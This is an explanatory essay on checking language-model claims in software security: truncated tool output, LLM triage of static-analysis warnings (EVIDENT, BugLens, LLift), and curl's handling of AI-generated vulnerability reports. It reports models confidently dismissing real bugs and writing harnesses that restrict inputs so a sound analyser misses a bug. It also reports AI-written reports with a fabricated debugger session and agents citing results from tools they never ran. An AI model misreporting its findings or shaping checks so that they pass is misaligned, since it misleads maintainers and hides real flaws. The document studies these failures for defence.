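Programs that shorten traces or lists of warnings can mislead in the same way as these archive-search tools. Suppose `average_positive` receives 300 numbers, of which only the 250th is negative. A trace with one entry for each value set during the run, including the argument and the returned value, has 903 entries. If a tool prints only the first 200, it stops during the 66th pass through the loop. Up to that point, `count` has risen every time `total` has. A model could wrongly conclude that the function counts only positive numbers, and a judge that compared this conclusion with the printed trace would find no conflict.

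The limit in this example is realistic, since Haque and colleagues capped their trace prompts at 200 lines. A note such as "first 200 of 903 entries" adds only a few words and shows the model that the run continued.

When a tool shortens a list of warnings without indicating it, the shortened list can give false reassurance. Suppose an analyser raises 140 warnings about a project and a tool passes on the first 20 under the heading "Found 20 warnings". An agent might report that a file has no problems because none of the 20 warnings mentions it. This mistake is worst with a sound analysis, because programmers rely on the absence of warnings. The C compiler Clang also stops after 20 errors by default, but it prints a message that there were too many.

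A single result can also have hidden limits. Jeffries wrote a prompt that asks a coding agent to compare what each tool prints with what its code does. A run on Hermes, an open-source agent, showed that its file search cuts matching lines at 500 characters without marking the cut. If a long line of code ends with a condition, the agent could see the action but not the condition that controls it.

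Better wording barely helped with the fourth defect in the table. The user had asked for the number of a page scan, but the output contained only a document number. Even when a label identified it as a document number, the models usually presented it as the scan number. A similar mix-up can happen with traces. In the commented version of `average_positive` shown earlier, entry 4 records that `total` became 4, but this happened on line 6. An agent could easily cite line 4, which exists and would pass a citation check.

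Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the difference between numbering systems. For example, a code viewer could require a prefix, as in `L6` for a line and `T4` for a trace entry, and reject bare numbers.

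## Leaving the verdict on a warning to the static analyser

Even when a tool describes its result accurately, a language model can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, therefore let only a static analyser dismiss a warning. Their system, EVIDENT, filters warnings about Android kernel drivers, the code that connects the operating system's core to hardware such as a sound chip. A language model prepares this code for a precise static analysis.

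### One execution or all of them

A warning names an operation and an error that might occur there, such as a write past the end of an array. To confirm the bug, a reviewer needs a single execution that triggers the error, which is why a reproducible crash is such good evidence. To dismiss the warning, the reviewer has to show that no execution triggers it. If x stands for an execution of the program and e for the error, the two claims are:

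- Confirming: ∃x: x reaches e
- Dismissing: ∀x: x does not reach e

A model can support the claim that a warning is a real bug with an input that anyone can run. To support the claim that it is a false alarm, the model usually offers only a written argument that the code is safe, and an argument that overlooks one kind of input can read just as well as a complete one. Wrongly dismissing a warning can also do more harm than wrongly keeping it, because a real bug that leaves the list may never get another look, while a false alarm that stays wastes someone's time.

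A sound analysis can establish the second claim, but analyses fast enough for the whole Linux kernel are too imprecise to rule out many errors, and precise ones are too slow. In an earlier study, Suture, one of the two tools whose warnings Li and colleagues used, produced 251 warnings about kernel drivers, and about 90% of them were false alarms. But a small part of the program is often enough to settle a warning. For example, if the code checks an index properly just before using it, the access is safe wherever the index came from.

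### A negative number that becomes 17

Li and colleagues' main example is a real bug in an Android sound driver. Here is a simplified version, in which the user controls all the values in `v`:

```
1  long v[128];
2  int items[16];
3  if (v[0] > 16)
4      return -EINVAL;
5  int n = v[0];
6  for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
7      items[i] = v[i];
```

Line 4 rejects the request with an error code. The valid positions in `items` are 0 to 15, so the loop is safe as long as `n` is at most 16. A reviewer might write:

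> Line 3 rejects any count above 16, and `items` has 16 elements, so the loop stays inside the array. The warning is a false alarm.

This explanation is false. The type `long` holds 64 bits here and `int` holds 32, which allows the following attack:

1. The user sets `v[0]` to −4,294,967,279, which is 17 − 2³².
2. Line 3 lets this value through because it is less than 16.
3. Line 5 keeps only the lowest 32 bits. For this value, that has the same effect as adding 2³², so `n` becomes 17.
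4. The loop runs up to `i = 16` and writes to `items[16]`, one position past the end.

Starting from 100 − 2³² instead would make the loop write 84 positions past the end.

The explanation cites real lines and names, so searching for them in the tool log would not show that it is wrong. A trace of an ordinary request would not help either, because the error appears only with a value that no normal user would send. The mistake is harder to see in the driver than it is here, because the declaration that makes the value a `long` is in another part of the kernel. Human reviewers and an earlier model-based filter both overlooked this bug, although the vendor had already published a patch that handles negative values.

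### When models judged the warnings

The earlier papers in the same series let the model judge the warnings. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis*, built LLift, which used GPT-4 to decide whether kernel code could use a variable before initialising it. An older tool had left about 53,000 such warnings undecided because its precise analysis ran out of time or memory. In a random sample of 1,000 of these, LLift reported 26 bugs, of which 13 were real and previously unknown.

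The paper argues that "conceptually" LLift will not miss more bugs, because its rules keep a warning unless the code must have initialised the variable. This argument does not cover mistakes GPT-4 makes in applying the rules. The researchers checked 300 dismissed warnings and found no real bugs. That result is compatible with up to about 1% of all the warnings GPT-4 dismissed being real bugs, which would be roughly eight, compared with the 13 it found. LLift also kept all 52 bugs in a set of known cases, but these were simple ones that the older tool had already confirmed.

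*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes BugLens, which guides a model through a series of questions about each warning. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it reduced Suture's 251 warnings to 33, which included all 24 known real bugs. People had dismissed four of those bugs by hand. The result depended heavily on the model. On a subset with 22 real bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 12 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed 13.

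The models tended to treat the presence of a check as proof of safety. The paper gives the example of a function that limits a number to the size of an array, but only if a configuration setting is on. A model that sees the limit and overlooks the condition will call the code safe.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied this habit by giving models true or fabricated notes from a static analyser. One false note was that line 12 of a vulnerable function checks for a negative index, when that line only contains `return -1`. Such false assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms, in which an existing check was reported missing, did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations.

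The difference seems to come mainly from where the models look. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. A model searches for a check when told it is missing, but tends to stop searching when told it exists. Adding a separate checking step raised this model's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new functions, but the gain for a second model was smaller and could be due to chance. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes for the experiment, so the results do not show how often real analysers give false assurances.

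Filters that let a model decide can still work well on some warnings. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, combinations of a model and static analysis removed 94–98% of the false alarms among 433 warnings from Tencent, while keeping most of the real bugs. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 a sample of 50 recent warnings about C and C++ projects. The agent dismissed 21 of 22 false alarms and only 1 of 28 real problems.

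On a larger set of small Java test programs, the same agent wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities (22%). The rate was about 1% for SQL injection, where the agent could follow user input through the code, and 85% for weak hashing, where it had to know which algorithms are unsafe. Xiong and Zhang advise against letting such agents suppress warnings automatically.

### The model builds the test bench

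In EVIDENT, the model writes an analysis harness instead of giving a verdict. The harness is a small program that sets up the state in which a piece of code is analysed. A driver function relies on objects that the kernel has already created and connected, and the harness has to recreate those that matter for the warning. Eva, an analyser in the Frama-C toolkit for C, then analyses the harness together with the driver.

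Eva uses abstract interpretation, which means it computes with sets of possible values instead of single values. Where it cannot be exact, it makes a set larger, never smaller. If even the enlarged set contains no value that triggers the error, no execution of the analysed program can trigger it. The simple analyser that tracked a range for `count` in `average_positive` worked the same way.

But Eva analyses only the program it receives, and the model wrote part of it. In the sound driver, the model could reasonably infer that `v[0]` normally lies between 0 and 16, and write a harness that allows only those values. The table compares the possible values under that harness with those under one that leaves `v[0]` unrestricted.

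| Point in the code | Unrestricted harness | Harness limited to 0–16 |
|---|---|---|
| `v[0]` before line 3 | Any 64-bit number | 0 to 16 |
| `v[0]` after the check | −2⁶³ to 16 | 0 to 16 |
| `n` after line 5 | Any 32-bit number | 0 to 16 |
| `i` in line 7 | 1 to 2³¹ − 2 | 1 to 15 |
| Write past the end | Possible | Impossible |

Eva would be right about both harnesses. The second excludes the negative values that cause the bug, as a repaired driver would. It encodes the false assumption from the written explanation, so Eva's result is formally correct but applies to the wrong program.

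A result for the harness H carries over to the original program P only if

e is reachable in P ⇒ e is reachable in H.

If this condition holds, any error that cannot occur in the harness also cannot occur in the driver. Fully checking the condition would require a precise analysis of the whole program, which is impractical, so EVIDENT instead restricts how the model may write the harness and checks for common mistakes.

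### From the warning to the verdict

The original detector supplies two lists with each warning. The value flow records how untrusted data reaches the suspicious operation. In the example, it runs from the user's data to `n`, then to `i` and finally to `items[i]`. The call chain lists the functions that lead to the operation, starting with the user's request to the kernel. Ordinary software converts both lists into a standard form, and the model cannot change them.

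The model chooses where in the call chain the harness should start. Starting earlier includes more of the kernel's own code but requires more objects. Starting later skips any checks in the earlier functions, so Eva also considers inputs that the real kernel would reject. These extra inputs can keep a false alarm on the list, but they cannot hide a bug.

To write the harness, the model looks up definitions in the kernel source, creates the objects and connects them. It may choose which function a pointer refers to, but not the values of numeric inputs. For each numeric input, it must write a line such as `x = abstract_value(x)`, which lets `x` take any value that its C type allows. The model doesn't need to identify `v[0]` as a `long`, because the compiler determines the type. EVIDENT also rejects harnesses that fill an entire object with zeros, since this would silently fix the values of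 fields that the model missed.

Three checks then look for mistakes that could hide a bug. The examples are from harnesses that models wrote.

| Check | Example of a mistake | What the software tests |
|---|---|---|
| Input range | The harness returns early if an index is too large, before it calls the driver | Each numeric input must still have its full range when the driver's code starts |
| Reaching the operation | An object lacks some fields, so the driver reads past its end and Eva stops there | Eva must reach the operation in the warning |
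| Following the path | A missing function pointer sends the driver down a fallback route to the same operation | Eva must not skip a step of the value flow and then reach a later one |

The second check prevents a missing alarm from being mistaken for evidence that the suspicious operation is safe. If Eva stops before reaching it, Eva raises no alarm there because it never analysed that operation. Python's test runner was misleading in the same way when it printed "OK" after running no tests.

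If a harness fails to compile or fails a check, the model receives the error and tries again, up to a limit. A harness that passes goes to Eva, which first runs a quick analysis and then a more precise one that may take up to 15 minutes. There are three possible outcomes:

- `not_a_bug`: the harness passed the checks and Eva ruled out the error.
- `still_a_bug`: Eva finished but could not rule out the error.
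- `unresolved`: the model did not produce an acceptable harness, or Eva gave no usable result.

Only `not_a_bug` removes a warning from the list.

### Results on 200 warnings

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. They compared it with BugLens and the coding agent Codex, which could search the complete kernel source and abstain when it lacked evidence. A second version of Codex was also told to avoid dismissing real bugs. Each system judged every warning three times, and the table shows the majority results.

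| Model | System | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 |
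| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 |

EVIDENT dismissed 48.8–63.8% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and none of the confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5, the systems that let the model decide dismissed 77–79% of the false alarms but also 27.5–45.0% of the bugs. About one in eight of the warnings that the standard version of Codex dismissed were real bugs (18 of 142). With the extra instructions, the agent dismissed almost as many false alarms and fewer bugs, but it still dismissed 11.

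Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because it counts a missed bug and an unnecessary inspection as equally bad. A program that dismissed every warning would be right 80% of the time, more often than any system in the test. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT judged 71.0% of the warnings correctly, compared with 73.0–76.5% for the other systems.

EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 leaves 98 of the 200 warnings for people to inspect. The model costs about $0.50 per warning, compared with $1.20 for Codex. The whole process takes about ten minutes, most of which is Eva's analysis.

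The label `still_a_bug` could itself lead a model to give a false explanation. With GPT-5.5, 97 warnings received this label, and 57 of them were false alarms. A model that summarised the result as "the analyser confirmed the bug" would be wrong in most of these cases. A name such as "not ruled out" would describe the result better.

Li and colleagues examined why 58 false alarms remained on the list with GPT-5.5, and in some cases found more than one cause. In 22 cases, the code contained the necessary check, but Eva was not precise enough to use it. In 21, EVIDENT had replaced a kernel function with a simplified model that left out something the real function guarantees. In nine, the harness started too late in the call chain and skipped a check that a caller performs.

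A system could try to restore such skipped checks. *AutoSOUP* (2026) describes one in which models help write harnesses for a bounded model checker. The system compares the conditions it infers with the places where the program calls the code. That could remove more false alarms, but a condition that is slightly too strict would hide bugs in the same way as the 0–16 range.

### Giving the model more control

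Li and colleagues also measured what happens when they relax EVIDENT's restrictions, using GPT-5.5 throughout.

| Who sets the input values | Harness checks | Who decides | False alarms dismissed | Real bugs dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No | Eva | 116 | 9 |
| Full range of the type | No | Eva | 99 | 1 |
| Full range of the type | Yes | Model, after seeing Eva's result | 98 | 4 |
| Full range of the type | Yes | Eva | 102 | 0 |

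Most of the protection comes from the rule about input values. When GPT-5.5 could choose the values, Eva ruled out nine real bugs, eight of them because the range was too narrow. A sound analyser is therefore not enough if the model controls what the analyser checks.

The harness checks account for only one further bug, so this comparison is limited evidence of how much they help in general. The weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mini, provide some more evidence. Across the three, six judgements of real bugs ended as `unresolved` because the harness failed a check and the model could not repair it. Without the checks, Eva would have analysed those faulty harnesses, although it might not have dismissed the bugs.

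The third row is the most relevant to explanations. GPT-5.5 was given the warning, the harness and Eva's result, and could read the kernel source. It still dismissed four bugs that Eva had flagged, without removing more false alarms. In three of the four cases, it reasoned incorrectly about C integers, which also make the sound driver's bug hard to see. In the fourth, it disregarded Eva's alarm because it judged the operation safe. Similarly, when Liu and Gao asked DeepSeek's model to check true concerns from an analyser, it rejected 45% of them.

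### What the checks leave unproved

EVIDENT's checks do not guarantee that the harness preserves every execution that triggers the error, because they test each numeric input separately and can miss a restriction on how two inputs relate. Suppose the set-up code returns early unless inputs `a` and `b` are equal. Each can still take every value of its type, but the harness no longer includes any execution in which they differ. Real bugs can depend on combinations of inputs. Two of the four bugs that BugLens recovered occur only when two user-controlled values meet certain conditions at the same time.

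The model also has to make choices that have no numeric range, such as how many entries to put in a list. If an error needs two entries and the harness creates one, the harness could pass all three checks and still hide the bug. The path check is also incomplete, because it tests whether Eva can reach each step, not whether a single execution passes through all of them in order.

The simplified models of kernel functions are another possible source of error. In this test they mostly kept false alarms on the list, but a simplified version that guarantees more than the real function does could hide a bug. The risk is greater if a language model writes the simplified versions. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Semantic Understanding in Pointer Analysis using Large Language Models*, propose feeding model-written function summaries into the analysis itself, and warn that an omitted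 fact would make the analysis unsound.

People who write harnesses by hand face the same problem. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026), a study of bounded model checking in practice, found that practitioners usually write small harnesses with few preconditions and low limits on loop iterations. It is unclear whether these harnesses are enough to verify the properties they want to check.

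The result of zero missed bugs also has limits. Even if the 40 bugs were independent, missing none would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%, and 39 of them came from one detector and two groups of drivers. The published results are majority outcomes, so they would not show that EVIDENT had dismissed a bug in one run out of three. Li and colleagues also developed the three checks on the same 200 warnings, although with harnesses from a different model. On new drivers, models might make mistakes that the checks don't cover.

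Some of the 160 warnings labelled false alarms could be real bugs. Their labels come from earlier studies and the researchers' own review, and reviewers of these drivers had already dismissed real bugs by mistake. If EVIDENT dismissed such a bug, the results would count that as a success.

A dismissal is also valid only for the build that Eva analysed. One warning concerned code that runs only if a function returns true, and that function always returns false when a certain configuration option is off. The option was off in the analysed build, so Eva correctly ruled out the error. A manufacturer that turned the option on would have to rerun the analysis, which is possible because EVIDENT saves the harness and the check results.

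This case also shows how a sound verdict could come with a false explanation. The suspicious operation is in a function of about 400 lines, behind several conditions on software versions and hardware support. A model asked to explain why the warning was dismissed might credit one of those conditions instead of the configuration option. Eva's result would not contradict that explanation, because it establishes only that the error cannot occur, not why. One way to test the explanation would be to turn the option on and rerun the analysis. If Eva still ruled out the error, the option could not be the only reason the code is safe.

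## Invented vulnerability reports and the demand for a reproducible crash

Ruling out an error in a program requires an argument about every execution, but a single run can confirm one. Anyone who receives a bug report can therefore ask for an input that triggers the error and run the program on it. The maintainers of curl have more reason than most to want such a test, because they have received a great many security reports written by language models. Their program and library for transferring data over the internet has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars and servers.

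### A debugger session that never took place

In May 2025, someone submitted *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) to curl through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The report described memory corruption in the code for HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol, and rated the risk high. It included set-up instructions, code for a malicious server, a session in the debugger GDB and the contents of a processor register.

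Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, later used the report as an example in a talk. Brockmeier (2026) recounts in *Open source security in spite of AI* that the function in which curl supposedly crashed did not exist and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg's (2026) slides in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, which appear to discuss the same report, add that the crash does not happen and the register contents are made up.

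Such details are easy to invent. The debugger's output appears under the heading "Expected Output", and the register supposedly held only the letter A, a common filler in demonstrations of memory errors. The subject was also believable, and a year later curl announced a real memory error in its handling of dependencies between HTTP/2 streams. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the invented report.

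### Valid reports and wasted hours

Stenberg has published figures on curl's reports for years. The table combines several of his posts.

| Period | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to about October 2024 | 73 of 477 (15%) | 19% were ordinary bugs |
| 2025 | Below 5% | About 20% were obvious AI inventions by July |
| March and April 2026 | 15–16% | More were ordinary bugs than before |

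Obviously invented reports explain only a small part of the 2025 fall in the share of valid reports. Excluding them would raise a 5% share to only about 6%. Stenberg suspects that AI also misled the people who submitted many of the other bad reports, but left fewer traces.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) writes that each report occupied three or four of the curl security team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, and eight reports had arrived in the previous week. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl. Crude reports took just a few minutes to dismiss, so the most convincing invented reports wasted the most time.

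The first countermeasures failed. Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open new accounts. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. The bounty had paid out more than $100,000 since 2019 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

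Invented reports had practically disappeared by spring, but it is unclear how much the end of the bounty contributed. Stenberg's early figures suggested that ending it made little difference, and the models and tools that reporters used may have improved in the same months. By April, reports of all kinds were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

This created a new problem, because accurate reports take longer to process than obvious nonsense. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to rest. During one particularly bad week in October, about ten new reports arrived each day (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*). Since October 26, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess and fix them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Under curl's policy, reporters also should not paste in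 long AI-generated explanations.

By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with about twelve per year before the flood. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that every one of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI, and he now describes such reports as typically accurate. The project also uses AI-assisted analysers, which led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026. AISLE, a company that makes one of these analysers, found six more low-severity vulnerabilities in August.

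### Running the input instead of reading the output

A recipient can test a report of a memory error in three steps:

1. The reporter names the version of the program and supplies an input that triggers the error, along with any script needed to deliver it.
2. The recipient builds that version from the project's own source code, with a sanitizer.
3. The recipient runs the input on an isolated machine and checks whether the sanitizer stops the program.

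Without the sanitizer, a real memory error could go unnoticed. For example, memory that the program has released may still hold its old contents, so reading it seems to work. curl's developers already run their own tests with sanitizers.

Bayes' rule shows why the recipient has to do the running. If E is the evidence in a report, then

odds(bug | E) = odds(bug) × P(E | bug) / P(E | no bug).

A language model can write a convincing crash log whether or not the bug exists, just as some agents reported results from tools they had never called. The log is about equally likely in either case, so a report with a 5% chance of being right still has a 5% chance after the recipient has read the log. But a correct program almost never crashes under a sanitizer. If a real bug always produces the crash, and something else produces it in one of every thousand cases without the bug, a crash on the recipient's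 machine raises the chance from 5% to about 98%.

The reproducer itself can cause a misleading crash. Because curl is also a library, a reproducer is often a small program that calls it. If that program crashes because it breaks the library's rules, the crash is real, but the fault is in the reporter's code. A badly written analysis harness can mislead in a similar way.

curl does not insist on a reproducer. In a guide for reporters, Stenberg asks for one that the team can build and run, because otherwise the maintainers have to write it themselves. They can later turn it into a test for the fix. Writing a reproducer used to be a hard part of a reporter's work, but he notes that it now takes only "a prompt or two".

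### An automated contest

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, required a reproducible failure for credit. In the final in August 2025, seven automated systems searched open-source software for about 143 hours. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that, to score for finding a bug, a system had to submit an input that caused abnormal execution, such as a crash. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the input had to work in a given harness, so contestants could not cause the failure with a faulty test program of their own. Five projects without such harnesses did not count towards the score.

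The other 48 projects contained 63 known vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had planted. Systems earned 1 to 2 points for an input that triggered a vulnerability and 3 to 6 for a working fix. They could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether a static analyser's warning was valid, but they earned nothing for a written explanation.

Wrong submissions reduced a system's score, but only slightly. A system lost 6% of its points on a project if half of its submissions were right, and 13% if 40% were. These figures fit a reduction of (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. A contest can be this lenient because a computer can reject a useless input with little computation. At curl, a wrong report could take up hours of several people's time.

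Five of the projects were versions of curl, which together contained six planted flaws. Stenberg (2025), in *AIxCC curl details*, considered these flaws rather straightforward and suspected that many tools could now find them. They are therefore a weak test of how well the systems would do on curl's real bugs.

### Forty-five findings from a laboratory

Anthropic's OSS Scanner searches open-source projects for security flaws and sends the results to their maintainers. On November 5, 2026, it sent curl 45 alleged vulnerabilities with reproducers. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports how the maintainers judged them:

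| Judgement | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five qualified as vulnerabilities. curl had recently raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have qualified under the old one. The completely wrong finding recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

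A vulnerability report can call a finding "confirmed" when the source code has only been inspected a second time. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model that reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, all of them confirmed this way according to the report's own description of its method. The curl team accepted one of the five, at low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already described. Five findings are too few to compare with the later scan, and hardly any of the roughly twenty ordinary bugs in the same report were false.

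### What a crash leaves open

When the reported input crashes the recipient's own build under a sanitizer, the recipient knows that the input makes that version misuse memory. A report usually makes several other claims, though, and the crash would look the same if they were false.

| Claim in a report | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The mistake is in this function | Repairing the function and rerunning several different inputs |
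| A stranger on the internet can trigger it | Reproducing it through the program's normal network connection, with ordinary settings |
| An attacker can take over the machine | A working demonstration, and a check of how often its conditions occur |
| The severity is critical | The maintainers' judgement of all of these |

A program often crashes at a different line from the one that contains the bug. In the most serious flaw that curl fixed in 2026, the code kept a reference to an object after a transfer had ended, later released the object's memory, and then used the reference. A sanitizer can show where the program released and used the memory, but a model could still identify the wrong step as the bug. More than half of the fixes that ChatDBG's model proposed for crashes in C and C++ programs addressed only the immediate cause.

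Comparing versions does not settle the cause either. A crash that appears only after a code change suggests that the change is at fault, but *PatchIsland* points out that the change may only have switched on a feature that was already faulty. The contest's organisers tested each fix against the inputs that all the teams had found, which would expose a fix that blocks one input without correcting the mistake.

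Severity ratings for a memory error in curl from June 2026 differ widely, and running the reproducer again would not resolve the disagreement. According to curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026), a sanitizer build reports the error only if an application uses one of two extremely rare options and then calls certain functions in a certain order. curl published no vulnerability above medium severity between October 2023 and October 2026, so it rated this one medium at most. *JLSEC-2026-1197*, an entry in the security database of the programming language Julia, scores the same flaw 9.8 out of 10, or "critical", and classes it as easy to attack over a network.

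Even after seeing a demonstration of a full attack, maintainers have to judge how severe the flaw is. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher who used the OSS Scanner sent curl such a demonstration for the serious flaw described above. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. But the attack requires the victim to upload data of roughly the right size to a malicious server, and it depends on a memory layout that differs between systems. Stenberg expects most attempts to cause only a crash. curl therefore rated the flaw high instead of critical.

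### Real flaws that do not crash

Strictly requiring a crash would exclude most of curl's real vulnerabilities. Curl confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and Stenberg attributes only 14 of them (17%) to mistakes that a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented. A sanitizer for memory errors would probably miss most of the other 67.

In one of these flaws, curl could send login details meant for one server to a different server. In another, it accepted a cookie that would apply to every site under a shared ending such as `co.uk`. In both cases, curl finishes normally without misusing memory.

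The recipient can still test for such a flaw. For the first flaw, a script could start two servers and check whether the second server receives the login details meant for the first. The result is as reliable as a crash, but someone has to know that curl should not behave this way. That knowledge comes from documentation and protocol standards, which a model can also misread. The contest included some flaws of this kind, such as inputs that make a program run an attacker's commands. Software can detect these automatically once someone has defined the forbidden action.

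The demand is also unfair when a report concerns a system that the recipient does not have. curl runs on more than 110 operating systems, and Stenberg sees AI-assisted analysers' ability to check code for platforms where the maintainers cannot run their usual tools as a strength. Errors that depend on exact timing are also hard to reproduce, because the same input may crash the program on one run and not on the next. If nothing crashes, the recipient has no evidence for the report, but the bug may still be real.
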